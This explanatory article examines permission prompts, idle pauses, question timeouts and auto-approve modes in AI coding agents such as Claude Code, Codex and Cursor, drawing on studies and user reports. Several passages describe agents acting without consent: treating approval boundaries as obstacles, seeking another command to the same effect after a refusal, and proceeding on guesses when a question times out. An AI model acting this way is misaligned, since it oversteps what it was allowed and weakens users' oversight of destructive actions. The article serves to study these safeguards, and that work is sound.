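# Permission prompts, idle pauses and auto-approve modes in AI coding agents

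## How coding agents stop and ask for permission

An AI coding agent is a large language model joined to a program that lets it act on a computer. A person types a task in ordinary language, and the agent reads the project's files, edits them, runs tests and issues commands until the task is done. Well-known examples are Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, Copilot from GitHub, Gemini CLI from Google, and Cursor. Their commands usually run with the user's privileges, so a mistaken one can destroy work or damage systems that other people depend on. Most of these products therefore stop and wait for a person's approval before some actions.

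Stopping for permission prevents harm while the agent waits, but it also delays the work. Users respond by leaving prompts unanswered, approving them without reading, or turning approval off. Makers have changed how much approval their products require, and several changed their defaults during 2026.

### One command through the agent loop

Suppose a developer asks an agent to "clean up the old branches". In the version-control system Git, a branch is a separate line of work on the same code. Some branches exist only on the developer's machine, while others are on a server the whole team shares, called a remote. The agent lists the branches, deletes a few local ones, and then proposes a command that would delete a dozen on the server, even though the developer never mentioned the server.

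The model cannot run commands itself. It produces text, which can include a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and what to do with it. The harness, the program around the model, carries out the tool calls and determines which need approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting cycle, the agent loop. The harness sends the user's request to the model, the model returns a tool call, and the harness executes it (sometimes after asking the user) and sends the output back to the model, which issues the next call. A session may repeat this loop hundreds of times.

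The check sits outside the model. This matters because, as OpenAI observed in April 2026, training the main agent to complete the user's task creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle.

How well the harness can check a call depends on the tool. The harness implements the built-in tools for reading, writing and searching files, so it can apply a rule to the exact path a call will touch. The shell tool passes any command to the operating system, and the harness can check only the command's text. Most makers ship a list of patterns to match against that text. Zhong and colleagues counted about 150 default rules in Claude Code, 122 in Copilot, 120 in Codex, 75 in Gemini CLI and none in Cursor.

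The branch example shows where such patterns fail. Git deletes a remote branch with `git push`, the same command that uploads ordinary work. A developer tired of approving uploads might save an allow rule, which lets a class of actions run without a prompt, for every command that begins with `git push`. That rule would also allow the deletion. Zhong and colleagues argue that filters classify the text of a command and miss its effect. They found this weakness among the causes in 52 of 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files.

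If the rules allow the command, it runs and the model receives the output. If they forbid it, the model receives a refusal and may try something else. If they do neither, the harness pauses the loop and shows a permission prompt, a request to approve or refuse that one action before it runs.

Waiting until someone answers is the safe default because the model's next step depends on the result of the last one, so an unanswered prompt pauses the whole agent along with the command. The branches stay on the server whether the developer replies in ten seconds or the next morning. A harness that treated silence as consent would delete them while nobody was watching. One that treated silence as refusal would keep them, but the agent would continue without knowing what the developer wanted. Waiting protects only against commands that have not yet run, and the local branches were already gone when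 the prompt appeared.

### Prompts, questions and plans

Agents also stop for reasons other than permission. They may ask a clarifying question about what the user wants. For example, an agent told to delete old branches might ask whether "old" means already merged or untouched for six months, and whether to delete the copies on the server too. Agents may also ask the user to approve a whole plan before they start on its individual actions.

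These stops guard against different mistakes. A permission prompt shows the command that is about to run, so it can protect files, accounts and shared systems from a particular action even when the model has completely misunderstood the task. A clarifying question comes when no command is pending and helps keep the work in line with what the user wants. Without it, the agent may write a valid command for the wrong goal. Plan approval lets the user correct a plan such as "delete all merged branches, local and remote" before the agent carries it out. It is a much coarser check than a permission prompt, since the plan may never name the dozen branches concerned.

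A change to one of these stops can alter the others. In Claude Code, for example, how the user approves a plan can determine who answers later permission prompts. Anthropic documents a plan mode in which the agent reads files and runs exploratory commands while the harness, in most sessions, blocks edits until the user approves the plan. When approving it, the user can choose to review each edit by hand or let the agent proceed in "auto mode", where a second model reviews actions in the user's place.

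Anthropic says auto mode also nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, though the agent still asks them when the user's request explicitly relies on being asked. A developer who chose the mode to avoid permission prompts will therefore also get fewer questions about intent. In the branch example, a question about intent was the stop most likely to catch the mistake early.

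### From approving every action to approving none

Each product offers several modes that determine which actions run without a prompt. At the strict end, Claude Code's Manual mode prompts before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Codex's `untrusted` policy requires approval for any command outside a trusted set, according to OpenAI. Cursor deprecated its "Ask Every Time" mode on 22 May 2026, and new users who want that behaviour must choose the Allowlist mode and leave the list empty, according to Cursor's *Run Modes*.

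An allow rule lets the agent take one class of action without asking. Some modes work like ready-made sets of these rules. For example, `acceptEdits` in Claude Code lets the agent edit, move and delete files in the working directory without asking.

OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* defines a sandbox as something that limits what a program can access while it runs. The operating system enforces the limit, however a command is worded. In a Git project, Codex by default lets commands write inside the project folder and read most of the machine, but blocks network access. OpenAI allowed the broad read access because compilers and build tools need files from outside the project, and it accepts that commands may also be able to read files holding passwords or keys. The sandbox would block a command to delete a remote branch, because that needs the network. It would probably also block deleting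 a local branch, because Git records branches in the `.git` folder, which the sandbox keeps read-only.

Codex combines this boundary with a separate approval policy. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the sandbox mode determines what commands can technically do, while the approval policy determines when the agent must ask. The agent works inside the boundary without interruption and asks mainly when it needs to go beyond it. How much this protects depends on what the maker allows inside the boundary. Cursor's default list of reachable network addresses includes github.com, so its network limit alone would not stop an agent from deleting a branch there. Cursor's reviewing model also doesn't check commands that run inside the sandbox.

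A model approver is a second model that allows, blocks or escalates each action in the user's place. Claude Code's auto mode works this way, as do the Auto-review settings in Codex and Cursor. Anthropic's published list of what auto mode blocks includes deleting a lasting resource that the agent did not create in the session and the user did not name. The list does not specifically mention deleting remote branches. If a user asks the agent to clean up "old branches" without naming them, auto mode will probably block the deletion, but a model has to make that judgement each time. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about these tools, objected in March 2026 that such protections are non-deterministic by nature, and said he trusts a sandbox with fixed limits much more.

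The most permissive setting is blanket auto-approval, in which all or nearly all actions run without a check by a person or a model. Claude Code calls it `bypassPermissions`, Codex has the flag `--yolo`, and Cursor has Run Everything. Claude Code still stops for a few commands by default, such as one that would erase the user's home directory, but it would run the branch deletion at once. Anthropic tells users to reserve the mode for isolated environments such as containers.

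An agent that never prompts can still be restricted. Codex can run with approval set to `never` and the sandbox still in force, whereas `--yolo` removes both the prompts and the sandbox. Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode never waits because it refuses every action that would otherwise trigger a prompt.

Most products combine several of these controls. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems on the market as of April 2026. It found approval during the run in 15, configurable boundaries in 16 and user-written policies in 14, and concluded that no deployed system relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. Defaults have since moved towards having a model approve actions, as the table shows.

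| Product | Runs at once by default | What happens to the rest | Sandbox | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (interactive terminal and VS Code sessions) | Most file reads; most edits in the working directory | A second model reviews most other actions | Optional | Anthropic, November 2026; for the sandbox, Zhong and colleagues |
| Codex (version-controlled folder) | Reads, edits and commands inside the workspace | The user approves edits outside it and network access | On | OpenAI, June 2026 |
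| Cursor (recommended default) | Allowlisted calls; shell commands that work in the sandbox | A second model reviews them | On where possible | Cursor, November 2026 |
| Copilot in VS Code | File reads in the project | The user approves edits there; built-in tools cannot reach files outside; pattern rules sort shell commands | Optional | Zhong and colleagues, 2026; not the maker's documentation |
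| Gemini CLI | File reads in the project | As for Copilot | Optional | Zhong and colleagues, 2026; not the maker's documentation |

The rows for Copilot and Gemini CLI may be out of date, because academic comparisons of coding agents age quickly. For example, Zhong and colleagues list Claude Code as asking before it writes to a project. Anthropic announced a different default in August 2026, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, and later extended it to interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. The default still depends on how the program starts. Scripted runs with no mode set begin in Manual mode. Because nobody is there to ask, they refuse any call that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for it in advance.

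### What researchers propose and what companies sell

Commercial agents offer only a small part of the permission modes that researchers have designed. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents. They started with 30 proposals and excluded nine for reasons such as applying one policy to all users. They sorted the remaining systems by how a user states a policy, how the system turns it into an internal rule, and how the system enforces that rule. Some systems let users write permissions in plain language, others offer fixed choices like those on a phone ("always", "once", "never"), and one accepts program code.

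Twelve of the 21 proposals try to reduce the user's effort, some by predicting the right policy from the request. Eleven express policies in a formal language, and twelve enforce them deterministically, so the same action under the same policy always gets the same answer. No proposal fully achieves all of this. Only three rely on the user to judge actions as they come up, the dominant method among the commercial agents.

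Michael and Roesner tested the Claude chatbot, the desktop agent Claude Cowork, ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes, and Codex. They set up fresh accounts in late May and early June 2026, granted a few permissions, such as access to a test Gmail account or a folder, and gave the agents tasks under each available setting. They then revoked the access and checked whether the revocation had worked. All but ChatGPT's agent mode relied on frequent prompts at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to give approval in advance.

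When agents stopped prompting, users also tended to lose control over what the agents did. ChatGPT's agent mode offered no permission settings for the remote browser it works in. Under its "Needs approval" setting, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, and its log marked the call as requiring no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. They conclude that commercial agents often force users to choose between many prompts and an automated reviewer that offers little transparency or control.

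That conclusion fits coding agents less closely than the others. Codex, the only coding agent among the five, did comparatively well. Its reviewer had an explicit setting and was off by default, and users could disable it at any time, though not for individual tools. Michael and Roesner also list only user prompts and a model reviewer for Codex. They omit its sandbox, which can avoid prompts without relying on either.

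The criticism that automatic reviewers are opaque is still partly right. OpenAI publishes its reviewer's default policy, Cursor lets users add instructions in plain English, and Claude Code prints its full list of rules on request. But it is harder to see how a reviewer applies those rules to a given command. When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, in most sessions it gives only the name of the rule that matched, with no written explanation.

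## What happens when an agent waits and nobody answers

An idle pause is the time an agent spends waiting for someone to answer its prompt or question. It usually begins when the user turns to something else. Suppose the developer with the old branches also asks the agent to run all the tests afterwards, expects the job to take an hour, and goes to lunch. In the third minute, the agent reaches a command that needs approval. When she comes back, it is still waiting, so the branches on the server are safe but the tests have not started.

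In July 2026, Claude Code users described stalls like this in a Hacker News thread where Thariq, a developer on Anthropic's Claude Code team, was answering complaints. One user said they had left the agent on a job that should have run for hours, and returned to find a question it had asked near the start. Another said they had started a task at bedtime and the agent had stopped after five minutes. These are anecdotes from people annoyed enough to post, so they show that long stalls happen but not how often.

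Running several agents at once makes the problem worse. If four sessions each need an answer every twenty minutes, the developer gets a request every five minutes on average, and another may already be waiting while she reads one. If each prompt appears only in its own session's window, she also has to find that window before she can answer. OpenAI has complained that a team of agents cannot keep stopping to ask permission to fetch a harmless web page.

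Anthropic has added several ways to reach an absent user. The release notes for *v2.1.198*, dated 1 July 2026, list new notifications for background sessions that need input. Another release changed the overview of running sessions to show what each blocked session needs from the user. Remote Control lets users connect to a session from a browser or phone, and Anthropic has fixed its disconnect notices, which used to show only a numeric code. Users can also suppress phone notifications while they are at the machine, according to defaultperson, a third-party copy of the changelog.

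With notifications, users learn sooner that the agent has stopped, and with remote access they can reply without returning to their desk. Neither helps someone who is asleep or in a meeting. Checking the project before replying may also be harder on a phone. Release notes list these features but don't measure their effect, so it is unknown how much waiting they prevent.

### How much of a session is waiting

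*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) reports detailed timings from 4,265 Claude Code and Codex sessions, logged during 43 developers' daily use between September 2025 and June 2026. The researchers wanted to help companies run models more cheaply, and approval was a side issue. Generating text took 3.3% of the time that sessions were open, running tools took 4.8%, and the researchers labelled 92.3% "human thinking".

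Zhu and colleagues define human thinking as the gap between the previous event in the log and the user's next message. If an agent finishes a job at six in the evening and the user types a new request at nine the next morning, those fifteen hours count as human thinking, even though no permission prompt was open. Agents therefore did not necessarily spend nine-tenths of their time waiting for permission.

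A small number of sessions left open for hours or days account for most of the total. The median session lasted about five minutes and consisted of a single request, with no gap, while the mean was 8.2 hours. Half of the gaps were shorter than about a minute and a half. When Zhu and colleagues capped each gap at one hour, the human share fell to 64.3%.

In the Claude Code data, time spent waiting on unanswered prompts seems to have been counted as tool time. Zhu and colleagues timed each tool from the model's call to the returned result, which would include any wait for approval. It would also include any wait for the answer to a clarifying question, because Claude Code treats its question dialog as a tool. Both waits would then be part of the 4.8%, along with slow builds and tests. Calls that took over a minute made up 4.9% of Claude Code's calls but 92% of its tool time. For a shell command,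 the timing alone cannot distinguish a twenty-minute test run from a twenty-minute wait for approval.

Codex reports how long each command ran. Zhu and colleagues subtracted that from the total time for 253,391 calls and found 77.8 hours left over. This remainder includes approval waits, but also scheduling, starting the shell and other overhead. They suspect that approvals explain the longest delays. Even if the whole remainder were approval waits, these would average only about three minutes per Codex session, and 99% of the calls had a remainder of ten seconds or less.

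Three minutes is probably too low for people who approve most commands by hand. A call that nobody ever approved would have no running time, so the worst stalls may be missing from the calculation. The logs would also contain few waits if many of the 43 developers had already switched most approvals off, even if the prompts had annoyed them. The logs record each session's permission mode, but Zhu and colleagues do not report timings separately for each mode.

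Zhu and colleagues' data do show that leaving a session idle costs money. Providers briefly store the processed form of a conversation so that the model doesn't have to reread all of it at full price. In these sessions, the stored copy began to disappear after gaps of five minutes and was almost always gone after an hour. An hour-long wait at a permission prompt should have the same effect. The researchers estimate that keeping the copy through every wait for the user would have saved at most $5,189 of a total $40,431, or 12.8%. They suggest, among other remedies, reducing how often users have to intervene.

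### Sixty seconds to answer

In July 2026 Anthropic tried to shorten idle pauses by letting Claude Code continue if nobody answered its clarifying questions within sixty seconds. The agent asks these questions through a tool called AskUserQuestion, which shows a dialog with several options. Before the change, the dialog waited until the user chose one.

Anthropic did not announce this. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.198* (2026), which compares successive versions of the program's files, found new settings for "AFK" (away from keyboard) countdowns in the version published on 1 July. Anthropic's release notes for that version list more than thirty changes but do not mention the countdown. The new settings show when the code was added, but Anthropic may have turned the behaviour on at different times for different users.

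*Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026) describes an agent that asked which approach to take while the author was working alongside it. The author paused briefly to think, then looked back and found that the agent had already chosen and started work. This happened twice more before the author looked for a cause.

Anthropic reversed the default in version 2.1.200. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.200* (2026) dates the release to 03:51 UTC on 3 July, less than two days after 2.1.198, and Anthropic's weekly summary places both versions in the week of 29 June to 3 July. This time Anthropic listed the change. Claude Code no longer continues by default when a question goes unanswered, but users can turn on a timeout. The complaint about three skipped questions is dated 9 July, so the user was probably still running an older version.

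Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026) describes an optional timeout for unanswered questions, which users can set to sixty seconds, five minutes or ten minutes. When the time runs out, the harness submits whichever option is selected, or none if nothing is selected, even if the agent recommended a different one. A second Classmethod article, *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, adds that the setting works only in a user's personal configuration, so a shared project file cannot turn it on for a whole team.

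In the Hacker News thread, several users objected that sixty seconds was too short for a considered answer. One user checked the product documentation on a second monitor and turned back to find the question gone. The same user pointed out that a popular plugin in Anthropic's marketplace begins by asking a long series of questions about what the product should do. Another had built stops for human input into a workflow, but the agent went past them. A third warned that the agent might overwrite work the user had not yet saved in version control, but did not report an actual loss.

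The missing changelog entry angered people as much as the timer. Users who relied on questions to make the agent wait had no way of knowing that it would now continue without an answer.

Thariq apologised and took responsibility for the decision. Users had complained that questions were unexpectedly blocking long jobs, and feedback on the timeout inside Anthropic had been good. Thariq conceded that the timeout should have been optional and listed in the changelog from the start. Thariq also said, "I did not really intend AskUserQuestion to be a safety gate", but acknowledged that it had become one for some users. One commenter doubted that Anthropic's staff were a fair test, arguing that people outside the company are less well equipped for long unsupervised runs.

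The change also had defenders. One argued that the dialog was never the permission gate, and that models are now good enough to pick an option and let the user correct it later. Another said that anyone who relies only on the agent to ask questions needs firmer limits from outside. That is sound advice, because the model may not ask. But how much the timeout matters depends on the user's other settings. If the agent asks whether to delete the branches on the server too and then proceeds on a guess, a developer in Manual mode will still see a permission prompt before the deletion, unless they have allowed every `git push` command.

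Anthropic had resolved a similar conflict the other way six weeks earlier. In version 2.1.146, released on 21 May, it added an exception to auto mode for questions that the user relies on, according to Matins (2026), a third-party digest of the releases.

### Timeouts in Cursor, Codex and OpenClaw

Cursor's questions also expired, at least partly by accident. In *AskQuestion tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, Devin Baillie (2026) reported that the agent sometimes received a message saying the user had skipped the questions when the user had done nothing. Baillie left questions unanswered in eight tests, and the message appeared in all eight, after delays of 18 minutes to more than three hours. In an earlier overnight session, it had appeared after 44 seconds. Once it appeared while Baillie was typing an answer.

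Cursor's staff confirmed the bug. When an idle connection dropped, the program closed the open question with an empty result and reported it to the agent as a deliberate skip. Permission prompts were apparently unaffected, because the handlers for reviewing commands and edits had a safeguard that the question tool lacked.

In June another user described losing half-typed answers in a forum report titled *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*. Staff replied that Cursor had removed "auto-skip on timeout" in recent builds, which suggests the skip was a feature rather than the result of a dropped connection. The user then reproduced the skip in three situations on the latest build. Staff later told Baillie that from version 3.10 the agent keeps waiting.

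Codex's questions can, by design, carry a time limit, after which the program displaying the question may choose an answer, according to Mercer (2026) in *Codex Auto-Answers Questions*. Users have seen the limit set to sixty seconds. Mercer reports that, as of 31 July, OpenAI offered no setting to turn the timeout off. Mercer is a pen name used by Aident, which sells tools for agents, and the article ends by promoting Aident's product.

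The model sets the time limit when it writes the question. Mercer therefore suggests telling it to omit the limit, but some users report that this doesn't always work. According to *Let a Codex skill raise a modal*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, the question dialog was available only in Plan mode. That should limit the harm, because the user can still review the plan before the agent acts on it. For approvals, OpenAI says Codex pauses until the program the user is working in responds.

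OpenClaw, an open-source agent, also sets a time limit on approvals. According to its documentation, some approvals have a ten-minute window, and the model cannot change the overall time limit.

### Choosing what silence means

Waiting indefinitely is the safe default, but it has a risk beyond the delay. The developer may approve the branch deletion the next morning, based on a list the agent made the day before. If a colleague has added work to one of those branches overnight, the approval is out of date. A harness could reduce this risk by having the agent repeat its checks when an answer arrives late.

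The harness can also treat silence as a refusal and let the agent continue with other work. Anthropic's kit for building agents once did this, according to jaan-to, a site that keeps a copy of older documentation. If an application didn't return the user's decision within sixty seconds, Claude assumed the answer was no and tried a different approach. Agents overseen by a model approver also continue after a refusal. This suits a job with many independent parts, since the agent can finish the tests and leave the branches alone. If everything else depends on the refused step, the agent may work for an hour on a poor substitute or look for another command that has the same effect.

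Proceeding on a guess saves the most time if the guess is right, but if it is wrong, the agent builds everything that follows on the mistake. This is riskier if the guess is logged as the user's choice, as happened in Cursor, because the agent may later treat it as consent. Anthropic has addressed a related problem by adding a statement to background task notifications that no human input has occurred, so that the agent does not act on approvals that nobody gave.

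An agent's guess is easier to accept when someone can undo it. Since 1 July, some of Claude Code's background agents no longer stop to ask what to do with finished code. Instead, they upload it as a draft pull request, a proposal that colleagues can review or discard.

Ending the run avoids both guessing and waiting indefinitely. Anthropic's current guide tells developers who expect slow replies to defer the decision, so the program can exit and resume later from a saved session. The work still makes no progress until someone answers. If the harness ends the run without saving the session, the user must also start over and explain the task again.

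What an agent should do when nobody answers depends on why it stopped. One Hacker News commenter pointed out that Claude Code uses the same question tool for authorisation, missing information and preferences, and argued that these should not share one timeout. An agent can safely guess which of two names to give a new file, but it should not guess whether it may delete a colleague's work. Mercer similarly recommends that, when the user is away, the agent take the narrowest option for choices that only involve reading and stop for anything that writes, deletes, spends money or widens the task.

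However, someone has to sort the questions by how serious they are. The user can do some of this in advance. One commenter reported good results from telling Claude that dinner would take two hours and to keep working until then. The harness can recognise some dangerous commands, but a question is written in ordinary language and may not mention the command that will follow, so the model has to judge how serious its own question is. If it has misunderstood the task, it may misjudge this too, for example by labelling a question about shared branches a minor preference.

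## Why a safe pause can lead users to remove it

Users have little reason to stay if an agent reliably waits for their approval. The developer with the old branches can go to lunch without worrying about the server. If she thought the agent might delete the branches while she was out, she would probably stay to watch and answer its prompt within seconds.

Because the pause is dependable, users can safely leave the agent alone, and they may do so more often and for longer. More prompts would then appear while nobody is there to answer, and the waits would grow. After coming back to stalled work a few times, a user may decide that the agent must never stop again and turn on blanket auto-approval, which takes only one setting. This removes the pause, but the user may still be in the habit of leaving the agent unattended.

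This is a hypothesis about behaviour, and no study of coding agents appears to have tested the whole chain. Zhong and colleagues make a related claim, that frequent prompts stall the agent and require constant interaction, so users approve everything blindly or turn on "YOLO mode". However, they do not separate the effect of the stalls from that of the interaction.

This argument could be wrong at several points. People may go to lunch whether or not they can depend on the agent to pause, so the pause may not be why they leave. Users who are tired of stalls may also choose something milder than blanket auto-approval, such as an allow rule, a phone notification or a model approver. Anthropic's sixty-second countdown on questions might have partly tested the argument, since it gave users who knew about it a reason to stay at the keyboard, but Anthropic did not announce it and it was short-lived.

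### Risk compensation

Risk compensation means behaving less carefully because a safeguard makes carelessness less dangerous. Leaving an agent alone because it will wait for permission is a mild example. The best-known study of risk compensation is about cars.

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required seat belts for all occupants, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and other safety features, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1975) reported signs that drivers had since taken more risks, and argued that they did so because accidents had become less harmful to them. His most confident conclusion, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate". In his account, extra deaths among people outside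 the cars offset the lives saved inside them.

Robertson (1977) challenged this in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, citing other research in which seat belts and the federal standards had substantially reduced occupant deaths. In *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States*, Robertson (1981) analysed 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes from 1975 to 1978. He linked the standards to substantially fewer occupant deaths per mile, and some 37,000 fewer deaths in total. Regulated vehicles also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, whereas more reckless driving should have led to more of these collisions.

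Graham and Garber (1984) noted in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation* that many researchers still inferred that safer cars induce more dangerous driving. Much of the dispute is about how large this effect is. Robertson's results are hard to reconcile with riskier driving cancelling the entire safety benefit, but some drivers may still have taken a little more risk.

Walking away from a coding agent that waits for permission only delays the work, whereas a driver who speeds because of a seat belt endangers people with the belt still on. The danger with the agent begins when the user turns off the pause, which is easier than removing a car's padded dashboard. Even a modest change in behaviour could therefore remove all of the protection if it led the user to turn off the pause.

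Developers report taking less care when they have a safeguard, although the evidence concerns sandboxes and other controlled environments. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Three interviewees said they paid less attention to prompts in a controlled environment. In the survey, 82.2% of those who answered the permission questions said they were more likely to grant a request there. This is reasonable as long as the sandbox works.

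If people adjusted to risk in both directions, a user who switched prompts off would return to watching the agent. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar adjustment in a survey of 203 developers. They found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy made up for it with closer review or more safeguards. In 48 of 77 pairings of a development activity with a type of agent action, more autonomy was associated with more approval without close review. None of the 110 pairings of autonomy with safeguards showed a significant association.

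The correlations in those 48 pairs were weak to moderate (0.16 to 0.43). They come from self-reports collected at a single point in time, so they cannot show that autonomy made anyone careless. Also, 57% of respondents said they watched the agent work, which may be how some developers compensate.

### Annoyance, fading attention and trust

Users may switch prompts off for reasons that have little to do with waiting. They may find interruptions annoying even when they are at their desks and answer at once. They may see so many similar prompts that they stop paying attention and answering seems pointless. Or the agent may have performed well for long enough that they no longer think it needs checking.

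| Explanation | When users would switch prompts off | What would make them keep prompts on |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | After finding a stalled job, before leaving the desk, or when starting several sessions | Quicker answers, even with the same number of prompts |
| Annoyance | After a burst of prompts, even if they answered each in seconds | Fewer prompts |
| Fading attention | After many similar prompts, with answers getting faster and catches rarer | Fewer or more distinctive prompts |
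| Trust | After many sessions without trouble, or when a better model arrives | A visible failure |

The people Salerno and colleagues interviewed gave all three rival reasons. One complained that the agent loses its speed advantage if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". A phone notification would not help that person, who is already at the keyboard. Zhong and colleagues describe the same reaction to sandboxing. When a harness repeatedly prompts for permission to rerun failed commands outside the sandbox, users tend to disable the sandbox entirely.

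Another interviewee worried about permissions at first, then saw so many similar requests that they "stopped caring". In the survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful about requests over time. Fading attention explains why users approve requests without reading them better than it explains why they turn prompts off, because approving without reading takes little effort. The effect needs more direct evidence in coding agents. Wu and colleagues suggest that future work test the hypothesis that developers review requests less closely as the number in a session grows.

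Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 57.0% said they were more likely to grant a request if they trusted the tool or its maker, and 31.8% supervised less closely once an agent had proved reliable. Deadlines also mattered. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and reading none of the output. A deadline leaves less time for both waiting and reading, so it fits more than one explanation. The researchers did not measure how long agents waited, so their results cannot show how much waiting contributed.

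Anthropic's usage logs offer some support for the idea that users stop approving each action as they come to trust the agent. New Claude Code users fully auto-approved about 20% of sessions, and the share rose with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic took the gradual rise as a sign of growing trust in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026, reproduced by The Greek Courier). But it noted that Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so part of the rise may have come from users adjusting the product to preferences they already had.

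Average use of auto-approve could rise gradually even if every user switched prompts off abruptly, on the day they came back to a badly stalled job, because that day would come at a different time for each user. To distinguish abrupt switches from gradual change, a researcher would need to see what happened in each user's sessions just before they turned prompts off.

Logs like those Zhu and colleagues collected could help, but an experiment would be more convincing. A company could give half its users faster ways to answer while leaving the number of prompts unchanged. If fewer users in that half switched prompts off, waiting would be part of the cause. If the cause were only trust and fading attention, the two halves would differ little.

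### What a prompt is worth

A simple model shows how waiting can make a prompt cost more than it saves. It is an illustration, with assumed values for almost everything, and does not come from a published study. A prompt is worth keeping when

p · d · L > a · r + w · q · T

The left side is the average loss the prompt prevents. The right side is the loss from reading the prompt plus the average loss from waiting for an answer.

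| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the action is harmful | 1 in 1,000 |
| d | Chance that the user catches a harmful action | 0.9 if careful, 0.136 if reflexive |
| L | Loss if a harmful action runs | $2,000 |
| r | Time to read the prompt | 10 seconds |
| a | Cost of a minute's attention | $1 |
| q | Chance that the user is away | 0.1 or 0.01 |
| T | Wait if the user is away | 10 minutes |
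| w | Cost of a minute's delay | $0.50 |

The figure of 0.136 is the catch rate in a controlled experiment on permission prompts.

With these values, each prompt guards against an average loss of $2. The prompt is worth $1.80 to a careful reader, who catches nine in ten harmful actions, but only $0.27 to a reflexive reader.

Reading a prompt costs about $0.17. If the user is away for one prompt in ten, the average wait per prompt is one minute, which costs $0.50 and brings the total to about $0.67. At that cost, the prompt is worth keeping for the careful reader but not for the reflexive one. Even if the reflexive reader spent only two seconds on it, the prompt would still cost about $0.53 and provide $0.27 of protection.

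If the user is away for only one prompt in a hundred, the waiting cost falls to $0.05 and the total to about $0.22. Even reflexive review is then worth its cost, although the user reads no more carefully than before.

Waiting for an answer delays the work equally whether the user then answers carefully or carelessly, so the people who get the least protection from prompts have the strongest reason to remove them. With these numbers, prompts stop being worthwhile for a careful reader who is away for more than about a third of them, and for a reflexive reader who is away for more than about 2%.

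The hypothesis is that dependable pauses increase both q, the chance that the developer is away, and T, the length of the absence, because people who feel safe leaving will leave more often and for longer. If q is one in ten and the absence lasts an hour instead of ten minutes, the average cost rises to about $3.17. By that measure, even a developer who reads the prompt carefully should switch it off.

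The rival explanations change other terms. Annoyance raises the burden of attention, a, fading attention lowers d, and trust lowers the user's estimate of p. Any of these changes can be enough to make someone switch prompts off, so we cannot infer the reason from that choice alone.

The example also treats all prompts alike, while real ones vary widely. Suppose 95 of every 100 prompts concern harmless actions and the other five each have a 1-in-50 chance of harm. The average chance of harm is still 1 in 1,000. At the original cost of $0.67 per prompt, a reflexive reader would benefit from removing the 95, but each of the other five is worth $5.44 even to them. Blanket auto-approval removes all 100, and a user who looks only at the average may accept it without noticing the value of those five.

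### Where the model is weak

Users do not know p, and ordinary experience can mislead them about it. If one action in a thousand is harmful, a user who answers 300 prompts has about a 74% chance of never meeting a harmful one. Those 300 uneventful prompts may feel reassuring, but they would be weak evidence of safety, since they could easily occur even if the true rate were several times higher. If the user comes to believe that p is 1 in 5,000, the prompt appears to be worth only $0.36 even with careful reading, and under the model the better choice is to remove it.

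Some harm also goes unnoticed, which makes a session look safer than it was. Among cases where Zhong and colleagues could determine the affected user's awareness, 10% came to light only later and 8% of users remained unaware. These figures come from public reports of misuse, so they exclude harm that nobody discovered.

People also probably don't weigh costs and risks this way when they choose a mode. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 kinds of work, from testing to security. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1%. The researchers suggest that habit and convenience may matter more than the stakes, although most of the variation remained unexplained. People seem more sensitive to risk when facing a particular request. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they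 checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully.

When a developer approves the deletion of her team's branches, most of the lost work may belong to other people. If she bears a quarter of the $2,000 loss, careful reading is worth $0.45 to her, less than the $0.67 it costs. She would then have reason to remove a prompt that is worth $1.80 to the team as a whole. An employer could set a stricter rule than she would choose, but it would also have to pay for the time spent waiting.

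The cost of delay, w, is much lower for a developer who can work on something else while the agent waits than for one who needs the result immediately. If w falls to $0.10 a minute, the total cost drops to about $0.27, roughly what the prompt is worth to a reflexive reader.

But returning to the prompt then interrupts the other work. Wang and colleagues point out that one request, such as reorganising a project's login code, can trigger dozens of prompts and force the developer to keep switching between the agent and their own task. If each switch takes an extra minute of attention, the total cost rises to about $1.27. Most of that comes from the interruption, so in this case annoyance would be a bigger reason than idle time for users to remove the pause.

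### Windows User Account Control

Microsoft faced a similar problem with User Account Control (UAC), the approval prompts it added to Windows Vista. Before a program made a system-wide change, such as installing software, Vista switched to a protected screen and asked the user to approve. DeVaan wrote in *Update on UAC*, a February 2009 Microsoft post, that Vista users could effectively choose only between all of these prompts and none.

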